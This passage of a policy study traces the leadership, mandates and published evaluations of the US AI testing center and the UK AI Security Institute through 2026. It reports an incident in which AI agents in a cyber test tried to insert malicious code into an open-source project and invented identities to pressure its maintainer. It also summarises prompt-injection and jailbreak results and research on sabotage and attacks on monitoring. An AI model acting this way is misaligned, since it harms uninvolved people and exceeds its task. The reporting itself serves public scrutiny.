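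Self-replication is the most surprising omission from the published tests. The order required companies to report on it, and Christiano had founded the organisation that tested GPT-4 and Claude for it. If he had been free to steer the tests towards his own interests, and had wanted to, this would have been the obvious place to start. The institutes may have tested for self-replication privately, as the UK institute did with biology. But nothing in the published results supports the fear that he would turn the US institute's focus to the risk of AI takeover.

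The tests of models' ability to develop AI are the most likely to reflect staff influence, since the order's testing instructions do not mention the subject. People who worry about loss of control have long been interested in it, because an AI system that can improve AI might make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. The joint reports argue more cautiously that rapid change makes safety research harder. They add that a model that cannot hack might still help someone build one that can, a reason for testing that would appeal to a security official.

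Christiano probably favoured these tests, but the idea is at least as likely to have come from the UK institute. Its February 2024 list of priorities included the ability to create more powerful models, two months before he joined the US institute. It also had a set of suitable tasks ready. Just over half of the task groups came from METR, which grew out of Christiano's own evaluation project. He may therefore have influenced the joint tests most through work he started before entering government, which the UK institute then used.

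The national security memorandum asked the institute to test whether models could automate the development of dangerous models. That request would explain why the December report covered the subject, whatever the staff's interests were. It cannot explain the test of Sonnet, which took place before the memorandum. The institute's leaders may also have advised the White House on what the memorandum should ask for, and if so, the request would partly reflect their interests. No public document shows whether their interest or the request came first.

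### Kelly's move to Anthropic

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving on 5 February, after a year as director. Christiano stayed on. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly's departure made the institute's direction under Trump uncertain, and credited her with the agreements that gave the institute early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

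Kelly later joined Anthropic as head of beneficial deployments, according to her Concordia speaker biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. The job concerns putting AI to good use, and its title does not suggest a role in safety testing. But she had overseen both the agreement with Anthropic and the test of its model, and an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to treat it gently. There is no public evidence that she treated Anthropic gently, and the report on Sonnet described in detail how easily the model's safeguards failed.

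## The US center's directors since 2025

After Elizabeth Kelly left in February 2025, the Trump administration chose two people to direct the US center. One lasted a few days and the other three months. Over the same period the administration renamed the center twice, rewrote its mandate and reportedly ordered it to stop publishing evaluations. This rapid turnover makes it easier than usual to see how much of the center's work depended on its directors.

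### The 2025 mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The Commerce Department made the center the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It also gave the center more commercial and diplomatic work. Staff were to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, study the adoption of foreign systems, and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

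The testing instructions changed less than Lutnick's rhetoric suggests. He named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks, all of which had been in Biden's executive order. He left out the order's concern with models that evade human control, but the joint tests of 2024 had left it out too. MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group.

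The larger change was the center's attention to China. Besides Lutnick's instructions on adversaries' systems, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them.

It is unclear who ran the center for most of the next year. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the institute had no permanent head, and neither did NIST, whose director, Laurie Locascio, had also left. Lutnick's announcement in June named no director. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, published in July 2026, reports that the center lost three testing chiefs in about a year but names only the two who took over in April 2026 or later. Paul Christiano was technical lead for at least part of the time. The center nevertheless completed its first two large evaluations of Chinese models before April 2026.

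### What the center found in Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came out in September 2025 and covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST followed it with *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* in December and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* in May 2026. In July, the center published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* and, with the UK institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

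| Model | Ability compared with US models | Safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges; GPT-5 solved 73.5% | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
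| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | No result in the report |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never refused in ten tests of building software exploits |
| Kimi K3 | Averaged 17 steps of a 32-step network attack; the best US models averaged 28.5 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

The censorship test is a clear result of the new mandate, under which Lutnick told the center to look for "malign foreign influence". Staff asked models questions in several languages and measured how often the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The 2024 joint tests included nothing similar.

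The staff also developed a better way to compare models across many tests, based on item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. The staff then convert the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

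On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so if V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The gap varied by subject. Both models solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%.

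DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models. The center estimated the gap at eight months, partly because it used tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those that made DeepSeek look worst.

That precaution mattered because Lutnick had used the first evaluation politically, saying it showed that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". In September 2025 the staff reported that an American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but in May 2026 they found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

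Their findings on hijacking also varied. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but American models resisted attacks the center developed for the purpose better than it did.

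The center published its evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. It completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. SAN reported that Kimi K3's release had revived a dispute within the administration over whether to restrict Chinese models. The center's results did not settle the dispute, because supporters of restrictions could cite the model's weak safeguards and opponents could cite how far it still lagged.

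### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, on Anthropic's technical staff. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct the center. SAN reports that the administration pushed him out after four days.

MeriTalk, summarising a Washington Post report, said officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell gave a different account in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, relying on unnamed sources and a Commerce official. She wrote that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in the process of joining. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

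The accounts agree that Commerce wanted Burns, then replaced him almost immediately. They differ on who made the decision and whether he had properly started the job. The Daily Signal corrected its article, which had said that Burns would leave the center. The Associated Press later wrote that the center's director had been "hired and then fired within days", which is closer to the Post's version.

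The Post's account is also more convincing because it includes a reason for the change. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes as a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and lawsuits followed. The dispute gave the White House an obvious motive to keep a recent Anthropic employee out of the job. The Daily Signal's version includes no reason, although Mitchell noted that the dispute would have made hiring Burns significant.

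Both accounts could be largely true, since Commerce could have chosen Fall because the White House objected to Burns. That nobody in the government knew Burns had worked at Anthropic seems less plausible. The job was on his LinkedIn profile, and Commerce is unlikely to have picked him to run a testing center without checking where he had tested or built models. Commerce probably failed to clear its choice with the White House first.

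There was also a legitimate argument against Burns, because as director he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models and of its competitors' unreleased ones. But an official can sell shares and stay out of particular decisions, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain, and neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentions an attempt to arrange this for Burns. Mitchell also cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon's designation was in force, so the administration's objection to Anthropic did not extend to its products.

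The White House reportedly objected to Burns over his employer, and no one seems to have criticized his scientific views. Two years earlier, NIST staff had reportedly objected to Christiano over his ties to effective altruism.

Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the institute. This was a closer formal tie to the company than Burns's, but it did not prevent his appointment. By 2026, an ordinary technical job at Anthropic was apparently enough to end an appointment, because the company's relations with the government had changed. The outcomes also suggest that objections from senior officials counted for more than objections from staff, since Christiano took his post despite reported staff threats to resign, while Burns lost his within days of an objection from above him.

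### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

According to MeriTalk, Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and worked on defence programmes at the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, adds that he had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary.

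Fall's background was good preparation for dealing with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House, all of which had an interest in the center's work. But Fall had much less direct experience with AI models than Burns, so the center would have to rely on its technical staff to design tests, as it had in the months without a known director.

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no one had given a reason, and Commerce gave CyberScoop no further details. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the department had not presented it that way in April, when its spokesman said that Fall would "serve as the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring.

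Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and had taken over NIST only on 30 June. The Commerce official said that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The center still had no permanent director in early November. An acting director who also runs NIST has limited time for a small testing center, and less reason than a permanent director to start a long programme of work.

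### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Senator Ted Budd described its main testing provisions in a letter to two White House officials (Budd (2026)). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

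Lutnick's 2025 mandate had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations. The new order gave part of the most sensitive testing to other agencies, and a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the center. Budd wrote that the center had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a short item on a little-known website, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. It says the halt was to last until the government had implemented the executive order. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, which is consistent with that account but does not confirm it.

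Budd, a Republican, supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA involved, but he asked the administration to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that other researchers could build on open results and that the center had used its reports to warn American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. There is a reasonable case for secrecy when a report would show attackers which methods work, but a report that gives only a model's overall score is much less dangerous.

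The center still published some results during the halt. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so the center probably released it after the 17th. It published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July, three days after Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation. Both reports are about Chinese models, which Trump's plan had called for the center to evaluate in public. The White House may have exempted such models or approved the two reports individually.

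According to the Associated Press, the center had still not resumed its safety reports in November, three months after Congress began asking about them. It continued to publish work on methods, including its draft guide to uplift studies that month. Such guides help other laboratories run their own tests, but they do not show how new American models performed.

Testing evidently continued. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. According to Reuters, the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

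### The White House and the center's independence

The center took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, around the end of September 2026. NIST's web page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The agency's menus still listed it as "Artificial intelligence" in July, and NIST last changed the page on 30 September. *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Chen, 2026) described another official use of the president's preferred term a few days later. There is no sign that the second renaming changed the center's testing instructions.

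Changes in the center's supervision were more important. In about April, the month of Burns's removal, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. In October The Information reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Burns affair may have been one of these problems, though the official did not say so.

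The Associated Press's account of the new arrangement was less definite. Its two sources, former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, described only a request to report informally. Neither news story includes a public order showing who now has final say over a test or its publication.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan experts should make such policy on the public's behalf. The halt to publication makes the critics' concern more serious, because outsiders can no longer compare the center's findings about a model with what the White House says about it. The halt does not prove that anyone has changed a result.

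Others argue that a small center needs powerful allies. Its findings are of little use if nobody with authority reads them, and the White House could act on a dangerous result faster than NIST could. Such allies might also help bring money to the center, which has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. But the center's allocation was still $10 million a year in November, about seven months after Lutnick's invitation.

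*Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) reported on 20 November that Cairncross, who headed one of the two White House offices that were to supervise the center, was out. Some sources called his departure amicable, but two White House officials told Axios that the chief of staff had pushed him out. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was to replace him, at least temporarily. The center itself had an acting director at the time.

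Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has instead proposed making the center a permanent part of NIST by law. A statute could give it a stable mandate and budget, and perhaps a duty to publish, but the president's appointees would still run NIST and the Commerce Department. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and take over in January, so the administration may face harder questions about the halt.

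### How much the directors mattered

The center's main changes since 2025 began with instructions from above, whoever was director.

| Change | Director at the time | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluations of Chinese models, from September 2025 | Unclear | Lutnick's mandate and Trump's AI Action Plan |
| Halt to publication, June 2026 | Fall | White House officials, according to press reports |
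| Plan to move three officials, October 2026 | Raman (acting) | The White House, after Lutnick's invitation |

Burns had no time to change a test. Fall had three months, but the center had already tested V4 Pro in April, and it published the results about a week after Commerce announced his appointment. The two July reports compared models on the same scale as the V4 Pro report. They added harder hacking tests, but the older ones had become too easy for the best models, and the UK institute already used the simulated network. This explains the additions better than Fall's background in government science.

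A director can influence things the published reports don't show, such as whether skilled staff stay or how firmly the center resists a political order. The Associated Press says the center has lost staff, and frequent changes of director probably didn't help. Fall left about six weeks after the halt to publication became public. There is no public evidence on whether he opposed the halt or had anything to do with it.

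The technical staff clearly mattered to the quality of the work. They committed to their tests in advance and reported that a Chinese model was cheaper, although Lutnick's mandate to compare American and Chinese AI required neither. None of the five evaluations tested for loss of control, although Christiano, who had long worried about it, was technical lead for part of this period. The center may have tested American models for it in private.

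## Security officials and political advisers at the UK institute since 2025

The UK institute also got a new name in 2025, and its next two directors were an intelligence official and a former political adviser. Unlike the US center, it kept publishing results, so outsiders can compare its work under each of the two.

### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the same speech he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes his promise that the institute's work "won't change", but it also lists several changes. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office,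 work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Ian Hogarth, still the chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. The institute had dropped bias from its test list a year earlier, so Kyle was mostly ruling out work it no longer planned to do.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He kept loss of control within its remit. Citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

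The institute kept its research on alignment, though the word "security" in the press release might have suggested otherwise. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a trade association's summary of the plans the institute published that May, lists cyberattack and crime alongside autonomous replication, attempts to influence people's opinions, alignment and control.

The criminal misuse team is the best example of a minister's instruction leading to new work. By early July 2025 the institute had published a post on how AI might enable future crimes, and no earlier title on its blog mentions crime. In December it set out its approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and early in 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models help with fraud and cybercrime.

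Kyle's instruction about foreign and open models is harder to connect to particular tests. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading Chinese open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But any institute concerned with hacking would have wanted to know how quickly open models were catching up, even without a minister's instruction.

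### Oliver Ilott and Adam Beaumont

Oliver Ilott, who came from Downing Street in 2023, was director before and after the institute was renamed. The government later promoted him to interim director general for AI at DSIT, the institute's parent department. Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ AI chief, replaced him as interim director in autumn 2025. The institute confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

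Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, and had run an AI research laboratory. According to his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had also helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents. He had advised on security policy in Washington, which was useful because Britain and the US had just agreed to exchange staff between their institutes.

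Transformer said the appointment would cement the focus on national security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called it a step "toward security and defense and away from safety".

The order of events suggests that the government chose Beaumont to suit a priority it already had. Kyle had announced the emphasis on security about seven months earlier, and the government had recently put "Security" in the institute's name, so it had an obvious reason to look for a director at GCHQ. This is an inference, because nobody has published an account of how the government chose him. He was also only an interim director, and may have been the best person available at short notice.

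The institute's ties with GCHQ also predate Beaumont's appointment. The agency's director sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. By 2 September 2025, when Beaumont had either just joined or not yet joined, the institute had published joint work on reporting flaws in AI safeguards with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ.

MLex's claim that the institute was moving away from safety does not fit what it published.

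| Period | Director | Examples of work on security and crime | Examples of work on alignment and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Ilott | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | First plans for safety cases on loss of control |
| February to September 2025 | Ilott | Future crimes; flaws in safeguards | RepliBench; ways to evaluate control measures |
| Autumn 2025 to July 2026 | Beaumont | Hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Sabotage of safety research; hidden abilities; attacks on companies' monitoring systems |
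| August to early December 2026 | Henry de Zoete | Zero Energy, a simulated company network | Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra |

Cybersecurity became much more prominent at the institute under Beaumont, although the titles of its blog posts exaggerate the change. No title contained the word "cyber" up to 19 February 2026, and nine did between then and 23 July. But the institute had tested AI models' hacking abilities since its first year and often reported the results under more general titles.

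Beaumont may have encouraged this work. In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint article with the NCSC on how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate their response. A director from GCHQ would have found such a project easy to arrange. But the increase also coincided with rapid progress in the models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack, a result any director would have wanted to publish.

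Beaumont did not reduce the institute's work on alignment. In his roughly ten months as director, it published at least ten posts on misaligned models or on how people might oversee and control them, and the first Alignment Project grants went out. Most of the researchers had joined before him.

The incident that led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests shows that a hacking test can also reveal a problem with alignment. Agents misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs of one challenge on 28 July 2026. The institute switches off some safety filters for such tests, according to its *Incident Report*. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* describes agents that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for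 most of these runs. Even an institute interested only in hacking would have had to ask why a model had attacked people it was never told to attack. In October the institute published an investigation of the incident as an alignment failure.

### Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* also reported that Nate Burnikell had become chief strategy officer. By then the government had abolished DSIT, the institute's original parent department, and Kanishka Narayan was attending cabinet as AI minister.

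De Zoete was a special adviser to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He also founded Look After My Bills, which helps people save on household bills, and was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser from 2023 to 2024. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading the government's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute, which he took charge of in 2026.

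A Labour government had brought de Zoete back that March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, which makes party loyalty an unlikely reason for his return. DSIT would not tell Trendall whether it had advertised the post, but said it had followed the recruitment rules. His task was to attract investment to Britain and help its technology companies grow. This background is awkward for someone who oversees tests of AI companies, because a minister who wants a company's investment may not welcome an embarrassing report about its model. De Zoete also described himself as an investor in more than a hundred start-ups. UKTN mentions no arrangement for these investments like the one DSIT made for Hogarth's.

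Burnikell had been at the institute since it was the Taskforce, most recently as deputy director of the research unit, according to the UK government, although UKTN presented him as a newcomer. With him in charge of strategy, a new director had less need to start again.

The institute was slow to arrange a meeting with MPs around the time of the handover. Byrne complained in a letter to de Zoete (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026) that MPs had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then suggested a date during a parliamentary recess. The request predated de Zoete's appointment, so he was responsible for only part of the delay.

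He and Burnikell have had more success with the prime minister, who read out their letter on AI research to MPs in November. His experience advising another prime minister probably helped. His influence on the tests is harder to find, and the institute's most publicised result under him came from a project that someone else started.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. Testers had planted a weakness in earlier networks for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so a model had to discover its own way in. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

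| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its simulated networks before.

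The models had no human help, login details or internet access, but the conditions favoured them in several ways. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching, and that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have.

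The institute plans to test entry from outside and movement from a foothold separately next time, which will show how much the mistake helped. It is unlikely to overturn the main finding, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. The institute also regards the result as a minimum, since these models can probably do more than this network required. It agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold, its highest rating for hacking ability.

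The NCSC accompanied the result with its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling all organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. One would expect such a joint announcement from an institute that had moved closer to the security agencies.

But the timing suggests that the institute created the test mainly because of what the models could do. It began building harder networks after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November, so work must have started by about June, when Beaumont was still director. De Zoete took over in August. He wrote on X that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer, so its staff will need to build another one whatever their director's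 background.

All three models in the test came from OpenAI. The institute expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but it still needs those companies' consent. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, which made some in Britain fear that only Washington would get to review such models.

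### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

A week before that report, Anthropic had hired Matt Clifford, who helped create the institute. He had helped design the Taskforce and had been vice-chair of its advisory board. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked him to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Kyle (2025), in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*. He then advised the prime minister on AI until the end of July 2025, when he left for personal reasons, according to Markson. Jade Leung succeeded him.

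Throughout this period Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would become its managing director of international affairs, handling relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA post but then quit. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reported that ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, so he would have chaired one of his employer's customers.

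Onwurah wrote to Narayan two days later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and the combination of posts a "clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of certain decisions).

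Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

The science minister's reply to Onwurah (McDonald, 2026) shows that officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. He was now to stay until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the government looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

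The original arrangement had some merit. Nobody has accused Clifford of impropriety. Anthropic said that he had no part in its commercial talks with ARIA and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. But much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and a chair who must leave the room whenever a decision might help one of the largest AI companies cannot do much of the job. Under the stricter terms, ARIA also had to forgo any new partnership with Anthropic while he remained chair. McDonald did not directly answer the question about conflicts too serious for recusal, but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

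The dispute concerned research funding and had no direct bearing on the institute's tests. Clifford had left Downing Street 13 months before September 2026, and there is no sign that his appointment was connected to Anthropic's refusal to submit its model. But his job could now include talks with the British government about submitting models, and he would know a lot about the people on the other side.

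### What the rules on leaving government cover

While Clifford chaired ARIA, he was subject to a code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which officials used to assess his conflict of interest. The separate Business Appointment Rules cover ministers and civil servants who take outside jobs, for up to two years after they leave government. McDonald's letter does not mention whether anyone applied these rules to Clifford's earlier work in Downing Street.

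Under the Business Appointment Rules, a former minister or senior official asks for advice before accepting a job that might raise concerns. The reviewer can recommend a waiting period, a ban on lobbying the government or limits on the work itself. For most civil servants, the reviewer is their old department. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed ministers and the most senior officials. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), the committee considered whether it was suitable for Michelle Donelan, who was technology secretary when the institute was founded, to advise a consultancy on online safety and free speech. The government has since abolished the committee and divided its work between two other bodies.

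These rules are most useful against a former official who lobbies old colleagues or sells inside information. They lack the force of law, and they do much less to limit other kinds of influence. A researcher who leaves the institute to work on safeguards at OpenAI would not be lobbying anyone, but would still know how the government attacks safeguards, although confidentiality rules would forbid revealing the details. The rules also do not address how officials treat a possible future employer before they leave, the concern that Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic raised in the US.

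Tom Brake, director of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told The Guardian that a person who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the institute began, now has roles at both Anthropic and Microsoft, and a ban on lobbying would not remove his knowledge of how Whitehall makes decisions about AI.

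The argument against a long ban on staff returning to AI companies is that the institute could not recruit well with one in place. Many staff took large pay cuts to join, and a ban would make the job even less attractive to people with the right experience.

There seem to be no published figures on how many of the AI Security Institute's staff have moved to AI developers. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, but not how many have left or where they went. The departures that attracted attention do not suggest that many staff are leaving for industry. Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues founded a nonprofit, and Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. But journalists are less likely to notice when a junior tester leaves, and junior testers may know more than a director about how a particular test works.

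In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), MPs asked whether the government would review its rules on moves from senior policy jobs to technology companies. McDonald's review covers how his own department handles conflicts of interest, and he did not promise to count the people who leave.
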